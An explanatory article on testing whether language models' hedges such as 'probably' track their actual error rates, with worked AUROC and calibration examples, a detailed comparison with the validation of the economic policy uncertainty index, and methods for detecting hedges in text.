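# Validating Hedging Language in Language Model Outputs Against Realized Error Rates

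## What a hedge says and what an error rate records

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text piece by piece using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. They usually answer factual questions with plain statements, but sometimes they include a word or phrase like "probably", "I think" or "might". Linguists call these hedges. When a careful person hedges, they are warning that the answer could be wrong. To test whether a language model's hedges also work as warnings, researchers can collect its answers, note which ones contain a hedge, grade them all, and check whether the hedged answers are wrong more often.

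The result matters because people act on the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Anyone with a long list of answers and little time will check the doubtful-sounding ones and accept the rest, which is sensible only if the errors are among the ones they check. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges that matched an AI partner's errors and hedges that matched them only partly. When the experimenters hedged all the wrong turns and no others, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. In another condition, the hedges followed the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, which flagged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones and missed some errors. People accepted the missed errors 62%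 of the time, slightly more than the 56% in the comparison condition.

### Doubt about the answer, and its lookalikes

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain. It can express a little doubt or a great deal. For example, a prompt for extracting hedges in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) lists "almost certain" and "highly likely" alongside "doubt that" and "unlikely". Some papers prefer the term "epistemic marker", which *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) also applies to words that strengthen a claim, such as "certainly".

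Linguists have used the word "hedge" more loosely than this. The introduction to the linguistics volume *Hedging* traces the term to a 1972 article by George Lakoff, who was interested in phrases that make a category fuzzier, as in "a penguin is sort of a bird". Ten years later Prince, Frader and Bosk, studying how physicians talk to one another, distinguished phrases that change a claim, as in "his feet were sort of blue", from phrases that only lower the speaker's commitment to it, as in "I think his feet were blue". They called phrases like "I think" shields. Shields are the hedges to compare with an error rate, because a grader can mark the claim right or wrong and then check whether the speaker flagged it as uncertain.

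Vagueness is easy to confuse with doubt. A speaker who says "it was around 1960" is being imprecise but may be entirely sure, unlike one who says "I think it was 1961." *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) treats "about" and "around" before a number as intervals, with "around" the wider. Because a wide interval is easier to get right than a single year, counting "around" as a hedge adds fairly safe answers to the hedged group and makes hedges look less informative than they are.

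Some sentences express uncertainty that belongs to the world. "It is unclear who wrote *Beowulf*" is a confident and correct answer, since nobody knows. Economists deal with the same ambiguity in newspapers, where the economic policy uncertainty index counts articles that contain particular words. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (Keith, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) re-examines that index and separates real uncertainty about economic outcomes from the uncertainty that a text expresses. A report that "it remains unclear" whether the government will act is useful evidence for the index, but in a study of model errors such a statement is mostly noise, unless the matter was settled and the model had failed to learn it. Ulmer and colleagues point out that even the grammar of a percentage can shift between the two, since "I am 60% certain" places the doubt in the speaker and "it is 60% certain"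 places it outside.

People sometimes hedge to be polite. A teacher who tells a student "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt that the student did. People also hedge to limit their embarrassment if they turn out to be wrong. That motive is somewhat related to the risk of error, but a hedge made for that reason is not an estimate of the risk.

A sentence can be both doubtful and vague, as in "It was probably around 1960." The linguist Skelton objected that the distinction between shields and fuzzy claims holds only in the abstract, and *Hedging* concludes that no word is a hedge in itself and that context decides. So any count of hedges contains some mistakes, even before the answers are graded.

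### Declining, and hedging on request

"I'm not sure, but I think it was 1961" is a hedged answer. Replies such as "I don't know" and "Which team do you mean?" are abstentions. An abstention may be the best reply a model could have given, but it contains no claim that could turn out wrong, so it should be counted separately.

Whether the prompt asked for hedges also matters. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses two prompts that both request a full answer in at most one sentence, but only one tells the model to hedge precisely if it is uncertain. Hedges are elicited if they follow such an instruction and unelicited otherwise. Most research has concerned elicited hedges. Ulmer and colleagues collected 53 publications on how models express uncertainty, in words or percentages, and found that 78% of the methods relied on prompting for it. Ordinary users seldom ask for hedges,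 so they usually see only unelicited ones. A model could hedge well when instructed and still give these users almost no warning, so unelicited hedging needs to be tested separately.

### What counts as an error

The realized error rate is the share of attempted answers in a group that turn out wrong when graded. The word "realized" distinguishes it from any error rate that the model or its makers predicted. The group can be all answers, the hedged ones, or the answers on one subject.

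The error rate leaves abstentions out of the denominator, and this choice can reverse a conclusion. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that lacked the thing the question was about. For example, "Geronimo" became "this chief" in a question about his tribe. The models attempted 98.3% of the complete prompts but only 66.3% of the incomplete ones, where they otherwise mostly asked what the user meant. The wrong share of attempted answers, or selective risk, rose from 39.1% to 52.0% when the detail was missing. The wrong share of all prompts fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models left about a third of them unanswered. Both figures are correct, but only selective risk shows how far a user can trust an answer the model gives. It should be reported with the attempted share,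 or coverage, because a model can keep its selective risk low by answering very little. Scoring rules that count only correct answers encourage the opposite, since guessing is the best policy when abstaining earns nothing, as Kalai and colleagues argue in a paper the study cites.

Abstentions are hard to tell from errors, and raters can agree with each other because they are making the same mistake. The two raters in this study gave the same correctness label to 92.5% of the factual replies that both had scored, but both had been marking many requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later audit of 468 replies reclassified 247 of them as abstentions.

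A grader also has to decide whether to grade whole answers or individual claims. Take the answer "Apollo 11 probably landed in 1969, and Michael Collins was the second man on the Moon." The date is right and the name is wrong (it was Buzz Aldrin). A grader who scores the whole answer will record it as hedged and wrong, which makes the hedge look appropriate. Grading each claim separately shows that the hedge applies to the true claim and that the false one is unhedged. The choice rarely matters for one-line answers. Claim-level grading is more accurate for long answers, but the grader has to divide the text into claims and decide which of them each hedge covers. Researchers should also set a rule for answers that name several candidates ("1961 or 1962") before seeing the results. Sadi and colleagues grade the content of any reply that commits to one or more candidates.

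### Two hundred answers

Suppose a model attempts 200 questions and gets 60 wrong. It hedges 40 of its answers, and 24 of those are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Unhedged | 36 | 124 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The error rate is 60% (24/40) among hedged answers and 22.5% (36/160) among unhedged ones. The model hedged 40% (24/60) of its wrong answers and 11.4% (16/140) of its right ones.

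The row figures are useful to someone who has one answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. They also help in choosing which answers to check. Someone with time to verify 40 answers will find 24 errors by checking the hedged ones, compared with about 12 by checking 40 at random. The column figures are useful to someone worried about missing errors, because they show that 36 of the 60 errors were in answers with no hedge.

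Discrimination is how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones, whatever scale the signal uses. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it with brain scans that a reader had rated from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Every abnormal scan is paired with every normal one, and each pair scores 1 if the abnormal scan has the more suspicious rating, one half for a tie and 0 otherwise. The AUROC is the average of these scores. A value of 0.5 means the ratings separate the scans no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

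With hedges, the wrong answers take the place of the abnormal scans. The table gives 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Only the wrong answer is hedged in 24 × 124 = 2,976 of them, only the right one is hedged in 36 × 16 = 576, and the other 4,848 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (2,976 + 2,424) / 8,400, or 0.64. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives a shortcut for yes/no signals, in which the AUROC is (1 + hedged share of wrong answers − hedged share of right answers) / 2. Here that is (1 + 0.40 − 0.114) / 2, again 0.64.

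More than half of those pairs are ties, so much of the 0.64 comes from half-points for pairs that the hedge does not distinguish. Muschelli sees this as a reason for caution. Without credit for ties, the same table would score 0.40 × 0.886, or 0.35. He found two commands in one statistics package that returned 0.60 and 0.36 for identical data because they treated ties differently. Giving half a point for ties is the common convention, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses it for language models.

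Error rates can change while the AUROC stays the same. Suppose the model answers 200 harder questions, gets 130 wrong, and hedges at the same rates as before, on 52 of the wrong answers and 8 of the 70 right ones. The AUROC is still 0.64, but the error rate is now 87% among hedged answers and 56% among unhedged ones. An unhedged answer on the hard set is therefore nearly as likely to be wrong as a hedged one on the easy set. Reporting only the AUROC would hide this from the users who most need to know it.

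Rare hedging limits how well hedges can separate wrong answers from right ones. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge had been on a wrong answer, hedges would have marked only about 11% of the errors, and the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.56.

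A labelling error of the kind in *Wrong with Confidence* can also change the results from the table. If we add 20 replies that read "I'm not sure which team you mean" and mistakenly count them as hedged wrong answers, the error rate among hedged answers rises from 60% to 73% and the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72, though the model's real answers have not changed.

### Why calibration needs a number

Calibration is agreement between the confidence expressed and the share of answers that are right. If a model attaches "70%" to a hundred answers, about seventy of them should be correct. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and accuracy, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

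ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

If a model gets seven of ten answers right at a stated confidence of 90%, and six of ten right at 60%, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers, which is 0.10 here.

A low ECE can be nearly useless to someone deciding which answers to check. If the model from the table, which is right 140 times in 200, dropped its hedges and wrote "70% confident" after every answer, all its answers would fall into one group with 70% accuracy, and its ECE would be zero. But every pair of answers would tie, so its AUROC would be 0.5. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both make this point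 about constant scores. Conversely, a model that states 20% on every right answer and 10% on every wrong one separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but at the same accuracy its ECE is 0.59.

Milder versions appear in real data. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares two training methods that reach similarly low ECE in most cases. With few labelled examples, one has a worse AUROC than the other, apparently because its confidence stays close to the model's average accuracy. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals with statistically indistinguishable ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043. The signals did not all cover the same questions. One had more than twice the resolution of the model's verbal confidence, meaning that accuracy differed much more between its high-confidence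 and low-confidence answers.

Computing an ECE requires a numerical confidence, which a hedge such as "probably" does not supply. For this reason, *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) does not compute an ECE for hedge words and reports only whether accuracy follows their order. In the 200-answer table, hedged answers are right 40% of the time and unhedged ones 77.5%. Suppose all 40 hedges are the word "probably". If "probably" stands for 70% and a plain statement for 100%, the gaps are 0.30 and 0.225, and the ECE is 0.24. If they stand for 40% and 77.5%, the ECE for the same answers is zero. The numbers assigned to a phrase could come from how readers understand it, from the observed accuracy of the model's answers that contain it (its marker confidence), or from how consistently the model repeats the claim when sampled again (its intrinsic confidence), and these three sources may give different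 numbers. The AUROC stays at 0.64 under any assignment that puts hedged answers below unhedged ones.

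## How economists validated a newspaper index of uncertainty

Economists faced a similar problem before language models existed. They wanted to know how uncertain people were about government policy, but no statistic recorded it, so they counted words in newspapers and then had to show that the counts reflected that uncertainty. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) created the economic policy uncertainty (EPU) index, which became the most widely used index of this kind. They aimed to capture uncertainty about who will make economic policy, what those people will do and when, and what effects will follow. They tested the index in five quite different ways.

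### From articles to an index

An article counts if it contains at least one word from each of three groups:

- "economic" or "economy"
- "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

Variants such as "uncertainties" and "the Fed" also count. The words can appear anywhere in the article and need not be related to one another. Baker and colleagues ran this search on the archives of ten large US newspapers, including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*, for every month from January 1985.

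Raw counts would mislead, because some papers print more than others and all of them grow or shrink. So the economists divide each paper's monthly count by the number of articles it printed that month. They then divide each paper's series by its own standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies) so that a paper with erratic coverage does not dominate the rest. Finally, they average the ten papers and rescale the result:

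EPU index for a month = (100 / M) × average over papers of (matching share / σ)

Here σ is the paper's standard deviation and M is the mean of the ten-paper average, both calculated over 1985 to 2009. Suppose there were only two papers, and in one month 0.5% of paper A's articles and 1% of paper B's matched. If the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points, the papers score 5 and 2.5, which average 3.75. If M is 2.5, the index is 150, or 50% above its 1985–2009 mean. The index has no natural unit, so it can show that uncertainty rose but not how much there was.

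The US index spikes at the September 11 attacks, the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 and the 2011 dispute over the federal debt ceiling. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since most peaks in most graphs have some plausible event nearby. The partial government shutdowns of 1995–96 provide more persuasive evidence, because the index barely moved. The shutdowns produced more than 8,000 articles in a large news archive, but only 1% of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, so the index does not simply count articles about political drama.

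### Readers check the computer

An article can contain all three kinds of word without discussing policy uncertainty. To find out how often this happens, Baker and colleagues had University of Chicago students read articles and judge whether each one discussed it. The researchers drew on a trial audit of 2,000 articles to write a 65-page guide to the hard cases. For example, remarks about uncertain tax revenue count if the doubt comes at least partly from policy choices, but not if it comes entirely from the state of the economy. New readers coded at least 100 practice articles before they started.

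The full audit took 18 months and covered 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012. Readers received the articles in random order. If they had read them chronologically and become stricter with practice, uncertainty would have appeared to fall over time. About a quarter of the articles went to more than one reader, which let the economists monitor quality.

The readers also recorded which policy words appeared in the relevant passages. Fifteen words came up often, and about 32,000 lists contain at least four of them. The computer classified the audited articles again using each list, and the economists compared the results with the readers' classifications. They kept the list with the lowest sum of false positives (articles the computer wrongly counted) and false negatives (articles it wrongly left out). That list had six words and did not include "tax". Adding "tax" would have picked up some missed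 articles, but it would also have wrongly included others, such as a 1991 report on Treasury prices that mentioned taxable securities and had nothing to do with policy.

They then built one index from the readers' classifications and another from the computer's. The two have a correlation of 0.86 by quarter (1985 to 2012) and 0.93 by year (1900 to 2010). A correlation of 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship.

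The next check concerned the timing of the computer's errors, and it matters more than their number. Imagine two word rules that each miss some of the relevant articles:

| | Calm quarter | Recession | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that really discuss policy uncertainty | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Found by rule A, which always misses 30% | 70 | 140 | 100% |
| Found by rule B, which misses 5%, then 15% | 95 | 170 | 79% |

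Rule A misses 90 articles and rule B only 35. But rule A gives a perfect index, because rescaling to a mean of 100 cancels any error that stays proportionally the same. Rule B understates the rise, so the results of any recession study that used it would partly reflect its errors.

Baker and colleagues subtracted the human index from the computer index and checked whether the difference was correlated with GDP growth or with the human index. The correlations were −0.02 and 0.004. With only 112 quarters, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.19 in either direction, so these results rule out a strong link but not a weak one. The two indexes have a correlation of 0.86, which squares to 0.74, so about a quarter of the computer index's variation is noise if the human index is taken as the standard. The results are still reassuring, because noise that is unrelated to the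 economy tends to hide real relationships but does not create false ones.

The audit has a large gap, though. Only 0.5% of newspaper articles contain both an economy word and an uncertainty word, so the economists saved their readers time by sampling only from those. The readers never saw an article that described businesses waiting nervously for Congress without using an uncertainty word. In effect, the audit tested the list of policy words but not the uncertainty words. Keith and colleagues later re-measured the index with trained text classifiers. The economists also multiplied both indexes by the computer's count of articles with economy and uncertainty words, which accounts for some of the 0.86 correlation between them.

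The index counts articles about falling uncertainty as increases because they contain the same word as articles about rising uncertainty. The readers found that this was a small problem. Only 5% of the articles they judged relevant were mainly about falling uncertainty, apparently because editors do not find it very newsworthy.

### Newspapers of the left and right

A careful reader can confirm that an article discusses policy uncertainty, but not that the newspaper has a good reason to discuss it. Conservative papers might dwell on uncertainty when Democrats are in power, and liberal papers when Republicans are. To check this, Baker and colleagues split the ten papers by political slant, using an existing measure based on whether a paper prefers phrases such as "death tax" (Republican) or "estate tax" (Democratic). The indexes from the five most Republican papers and the five most Democratic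 papers have a correlation of 0.92.

The high correlation between the two indexes is good evidence that partisanship does not drive their ups and downs, but it cannot reveal a bias that all ten papers share. If "uncertainty" became a fashionable word among journalists, both indexes would rise and the correlation would stay high. Agreement among the raters in Sadi and colleagues' study had the same weakness, because it came partly from a shared mistake.

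### Markets, central bankers and stock jumps

The VIX is the obvious source of evidence from outside the newspapers. It uses option prices to estimate how volatile the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, will be over the next 30 days. Options are contracts that pay off if share prices move far enough, so they cost more when investors expect large moves.

The EPU index and the VIX are supposed to measure different things, and their correlation is only 0.58. The VIX rose more in the Asian financial crisis and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, while the newspaper index rose more during wars in the Gulf and disputes over taxes. To test whether the difference in subject explained why the correlation was not higher, Baker and colleagues replaced the policy words with "stock price", "equity price" and "stock market". The correlation rose to 0.73 on the first attempt, without a search for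 the best words.

This is probably their most convincing comparison, because the VIX depends on how traders spend their money rather than on the words journalists use. It shows that counting words can track a kind of uncertainty that is also measured independently. However, it directly validates only the stock market version of the index and supports the policy version by analogy.

The economists next compared the EPU index with the Beige Book, a report the Federal Reserve publishes eight times a year on what businesses and other contacts tell its regional banks. They counted words beginning with "uncertain" and read each passage to see whether it concerned policy. The resulting series has a correlation of 0.54 with the EPU index. The Beige Book series barely reacted to the financial crisis at first and began to rise only in the second half of 2009.

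They also listed every day from 1900 to 2012 on which the US stock market moved by more than 2.5%, and read the next day's *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* to see how reporters explained the move. The number of jumps per year that the papers attributed to policy news has a correlation of 0.78 with the annual index. This is the highest figure of the three but not the best evidence, because although the jumps are market data, the explanations come from two of the six newspapers that supply the index for those years. Journalists who tend to attribute events to policy would raise both the index and the count of policy jumps.

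None of these comparisons can easily separate uncertainty from bad news. The EPU index has a correlation of −0.74 with the University of Michigan's survey of consumer sentiment, stronger than its correlation with the VIX. Baker and colleagues estimated how far industrial production tends to fall after a jump in the index. When they added consumer sentiment to the model, the estimated fall shrank by a third or a half, depending on whether they assumed the index or sentiment moved first. They acknowledge that the index and sentiment overlap. The index has a correlation of 0.42 with a measure that Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng built from errors in economic forecasts.

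### Companies with more at stake

If the index measures policy uncertainty, it should matter most to companies that depend on the government. Makers of guided missiles and space vehicles get 78% of their revenue from federal sales, while most other industries get very little. Baker and colleagues used these differences to test the index on 5,460 listed companies, using data from 1996 to 2012.

The economists first removed the effects of anything that affected all companies in the same quarter, such as a general market panic, and of anything permanent about each company. They then tested whether the volatility implied by a company's options rose more with the index when the company sold more to the government. For a company that gets half its revenue from the government, a 1% rise in the index goes with an extra rise of about 0.11% in implied volatility.

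To test whether these companies were simply sensitive to any kind of uncertainty, the economists included both the VIX and the newspaper index in the same model. For the average company, the VIX was the better guide, and the index added nothing useful. Companies that sold to the government reacted to policy uncertainty, while the VIX made no detectable difference for them. This is good evidence that the policy words help the index measure uncertainty about policy in particular.

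Investment and hiring followed the same pattern. The index rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012. The estimates imply that a rise of this size causes a one-time drop of about 0.7 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate of a company that sells a quarter of its output to the government, compared with a median rate of 4.2%. Sales did not change significantly, which fits the theory that uncertain companies postpone decisions that are costly to reverse but keep selling what they already make.

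The results hold up when the economists control for forecasts of government purchases, so government contractors' worries about budget cuts they fully expect are unlikely to explain all of them. The economists do not claim to have proved cause and effect, because policy also responds to the economy. The test shows that the index contains some information about policy uncertainty, but a fairly noisy index could also pass it.

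### Why popularity is weak evidence

Baker and colleagues also point out that Bloomberg, Reuters and other data services carry the index because banks, hedge funds and companies ask for it. They call this "market use validation". FRED, the free database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, still publishes the index, and its *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* page lists a value of 386.6 for January 2026.

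Use of the EPU index is weak evidence that it is accurate, because users can't tell when it is wrong. People who rely on a bad weather forecast get wet and stop using it, but a bank that subscribes to the index never learns the true level of policy uncertainty. The bank may subscribe because the index is convenient, updated often, or quoted by competitors, and none of these reasons requires the index to be accurate.

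### The VIX after 2016

Soon after Baker and colleagues published their results, the link between their policy index and the VIX seemed to weaken. In November 2016, when Donald Trump won the US presidential election, the policy index reached 254, then its third-highest level in 32 years. The VIX fell, and on 8 May 2017 it closed at 9.77, its lowest since 1993. Pastor and Veronesi (2017) calculated a correlation between the two of 48% from 2000 onwards but only 16% in the year to April 2017. A correlation from twelve monthly values is very imprecise, so the gap in levels is the stronger evidence.

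Pastor and Veronesi explained how volatility can stay low when policy is uncertain. In their model, volatility depends on uncertainty multiplied by the precision of political signals. Investors trade when news changes their minds about what the government will do. If politicians keep contradicting themselves, investors learn little from each statement and prices move little. Pastor and Veronesi expected the signals to become informative again eventually, and predicted that the policy index would be high the next time the VIX rose sharply.

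In *High policy uncertainty and low implied market volatility*, Białkowski, Dang and Wei (2022) concluded that three further factors weaken the link between the two measures in the United States and the United Kingdom: poor political signals, disagreement among investors and very strong stock markets. Martorana and Mistak (2025), writing for the European Central Bank in *Financial market volatility and economic policy uncertainty*, describe a similar episode. Policy uncertainty surged from the autumn of 2024 while markets stayed fairly calm. Then the United States announced new tariffs on 2 April 2025, share prices fell, and the VIX rose sharply. In German data, they found that the two measures are more likely to diverge when shares have been rising for several months.

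The April 2025 episode matches the 2017 prediction, but the policy index had already been high for months, so almost any jump in the VIX would have matched it. The gap between the two measures also came back. *Market calm, policy noise, and the risk of volatility repricing* (Thiagarajan, Im and Parab, 2026), a paper from the asset manager State Street, estimated the relationship between them from 2000 to October 2016 and projected it forward. From November 2024 the policy index averaged about 340, more than three times its earlier average. That implies a VIX of about 37, but the VIX actually averaged 19.

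Thiagarajan and colleagues call the ratio of the actual to the implied VIX (0.51 in this period) a measure of how precise political signals are. But the ratio measures only the size of the gap. Signals could be half as informative as they used to be, or the index could have drifted upwards, for example because newspapers now write about policy uncertainty more readily than in 2005. They argue against drift because their results are similar after controlling for a second index, which counts articles about stock market volatility. But that index comes from the same newspaper database, so it might not reveal a change in how journalists write.

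Daily swings complicate the comparison further. The VIX recently fell from 40 to below 19 in six trading sessions, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Just Made History* (2026). A monthly average would smooth out much of that drop.

Nobody knows the true level of policy uncertainty. Economists count agreement between the index and the VIX in the index's favour, but they can attribute disagreement to the markets, the politicians or the difference in subject, and any of these explanations may be right. A high correlation can't be strong evidence for the index if a low one would not count against it. The company results are less affected by this problem because they depend on which companies react most, not on whether two national series move together.

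### The same tests in Poland

Researchers still use these tests. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*, Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang (2026) used the same steps and a Polish word list to build an index from six newspapers, covering January 2000 to June 2026. They ran a human audit, compared left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers, and checked the index against the VIX.

Their audit was smaller but better documented. Three readers coded 600 articles without knowing how the computer had classified them. When two readers coded the same article independently, they agreed 87.5% of the time. Of the articles the computer had counted, 70.2% were about economic policy uncertainty. False positives and false negatives together came to 29.6% after weighting. Landowska and colleagues warn that a word list chosen on one sample looks better on that sample than it is. They chose their own list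 from six versions by comparing errors on these same 600 articles, so the 29.6% is probably a little too low.

A 30% error rate need not ruin the index if it stays steady over time. But 600 articles over 26 years is fewer than six per quarter, too few to build a quarterly human index and check the timing of the errors as the American team did.

They also tested the index more formally against known events. It rose clearly in five of seven episodes when policy should have become more uncertain, most of all after the Brexit referendum. It stayed flat or fell during three big stories that they had classed as unrelated to economic policy. One of these, the 2010 Smolensk air disaster, is a strange choice because it killed the president and the governor of the central bank, which might be expected to create some uncertainty about economic policy. If the index had risen then, they could easily have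 counted that as a success.

The most useful warning from Landowska and colleagues is that two series can correlate strongly just because both rise over time. The level of the Polish index has a correlation of 0.89 with the price of gold, but both rose over the period. When they compared monthly changes instead, the correlation with gold fell to 0.03. The correlation with the VIX was 0.26, almost the same as with the American policy index, so the Polish index does not clearly separate foreign policy uncertainty from general nervousness in the markets.

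The correlation between one liberal and one conservative newspaper also fell, from 0.66 in levels to 0.07 in monthly changes. The researchers attributed this to noise in the monthly counts of single newspapers, since even the most similar pair of papers reached only 0.34. That explanation is reasonable, and a further test found no general tendency for papers to write more about uncertainty when their own side was out of power. Still, the American correlations of 0.58 and 0.92 are for levels, and it would be useful to know what they are for monthly changes.

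### Answers that can be graded

A language model's hedges are much easier to check against the truth than a newspaper index of uncertainty. If a model writes that Apollo 11 "probably" landed in 1969, a grader can look up the date. Economists could not look up how uncertain policy really was in March 2009, so they had to judge their index by the VIX, the Beige Book and the share prices of missile makers. Anyone who counts hedges will still need human readers to check the count, and will need to know whether counting mistakes are worse on some subjects than others.

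## Finding hedges in text: word lists, human readers and classifiers

The error rates in the 200-answer table depend on knowing which 40 answers are hedged. Researchers usually have thousands of answers to sort, so they match the text against a list of words, pay people to read it, or ask a language model to label it. Four sentences that a model might write show why this is harder than it sounds:

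- "There is no doubt that Canberra is the capital of Australia."
- "Swiss citizens may vote from the age of 18."
- "Darwin wrote 'I think' above his first sketch of an evolutionary tree."
- "Mozart was probably born in Salzburg and died in Vienna."

The first three examples contain "doubt", "may" and "I think", but no hedged claims. In the fourth, "probably" applies to Mozart's birthplace, but it is unclear whether it also applies to where he died.

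### Word lists

Counting words takes the least work of these methods, and anyone can repeat the count and get the same result. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used word counts to measure how confident models sounded when they judged everyday moral disputes. It subtracted the number of uncertain words, such as "perhaps" and "seems", from the number of confident words, such as "clearly" and "definitely", and expressed the result per 100 words. A 50-word explanation with one "clearly" and two uses of "perhaps" would score −2.

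Researchers disagree about which words count as hedges. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You should probably read this*, give "clearly" as an example of a hedge, grouping it with weasel words such as "some believe". "Likely" is one of the 70 hedging phrases in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025), but Sadi and colleagues, who coded answers as hedged, qualified or assertive, put it in the qualified group along with plain statements. Two studies could therefore report very different amounts of hedging in the same answers.

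A simple list that includes "doubt" would count the Canberra sentence as hedged. The usual fix is a negation rule, which ignores a hedge word if "no" or "not" comes shortly before it. But this rule misses hedges that depend on a negation. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) lists about thirty phrases that mark a medical finding as possible, and nine of them are negative, such as "cannot rule out" and "is not excluded". Listing whole phrases is safer, but someone has to think of every phrase in advance. *Emergent Convergence* takes this approach and lists "no doubt" and "without a doubt" as expressions of certainty.

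The other three sentences are harder to repair. Removing "may" from the list fixes the sentence about voting, but the list then misses "it may have been 1961". Skipping quoted text fixes the one about Darwin, but only if the model used quotation marks. No list can determine which part of the Mozart sentence "probably" applies to, which is called the word's scope. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026), which uses lists of hedges and negations, acknowledges that they do not model scope.

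*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) compared word lists with a language model on 32,625 sentences from interviews with four public commentators. The list marked 547 of the investor Ray Dalio's sentences as emphatic, but the language model classified 223 of them (41%) differently, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. In one of these sentences, Dalio described himself as "never absolutely totally confident", and the list counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. In another, it counted "certain" in "a certain body".

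Chen's main result is less convincing. The monthly correlation between Dalio's negative language and his emphatic language was 0.85 with the word list and only 0.21 with the language model, and Chen blames the word list for the difference. But the published formula for the word scores multiplies each month's rate by the number of interviews that month. A month with five interviews would score about five times as high on every kind of word as a month with one, so any two kinds of word would tend to rise and fall together. This might also be why negative words correlated just as strongly with hedging words (0.87). The language model's scores avoid this problem because they are shares of sentences, so better labelling may explain only part of the difference. Chen also had no human labels to check which method was right about the 223 sentences.

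### Human readers

A careful reader can interpret the sentences about Canberra, voting and Darwin fairly easily. The Mozart sentence needs a rule, for example that a hedge covers every claim up to the next full stop unless the wording rules this out. Researchers check whether readers apply such rules consistently by having two readers label the same answers.

Raw agreement can be misleading when hedges are rare. If two readers each mark a random 10% of answers as hedged, they will agree on 82% of them by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

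kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two readers who each mark 10% of answers as hedged, and who agree on 90% of answers, have a kappa of only 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024), by Paige, Soubki and colleagues, one researcher marked every hedge in transcripts of people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon. A trained assistant coded about a tenth of the transcripts again, and the two coders' agreement reached a kappa of 0.985. The team then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels and examined 100 cases where it seemed to be wrong. In 34 of them, the problem was the human label. Some of these were oversights, and others involved ambiguous phrases such as "he just hits the ground", where "just" could mean "only"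 or soften the claim. The full set therefore contained a fair number of doubtful labels despite near-perfect agreement on the sample.

Sadi and colleagues' two raters agreed less at first, with a kappa of 0.498 for how uncertain the answers sounded. They reread their definitions and scored the same replies again, reaching a kappa of 1.0 on 359 replies. The first figure is probably a better guide to how well two new readers would agree using the same instructions. The same raters also marked the answers right or wrong, so they may have noticed hedges more readily in answers they knew were wrong.

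### Language models as labellers

A language model can read far more answers than people can. Researchers give it a definition of a hedge, the text and a format for its reply. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* splits answers into sentences and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to extract the hedge from each one. A manual check of 300 samples found a precision of 0.97 (the share of extracted hedges that are real) and a recall of 1.0 (the share of real hedges that the model extracts).

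Those scores are excellent, but the task was fairly easy because the researchers had told the answering models to use at most one hedge per sentence and discarded sentences with more. Hedges that models use in long answers without being told to are likely to be messier.

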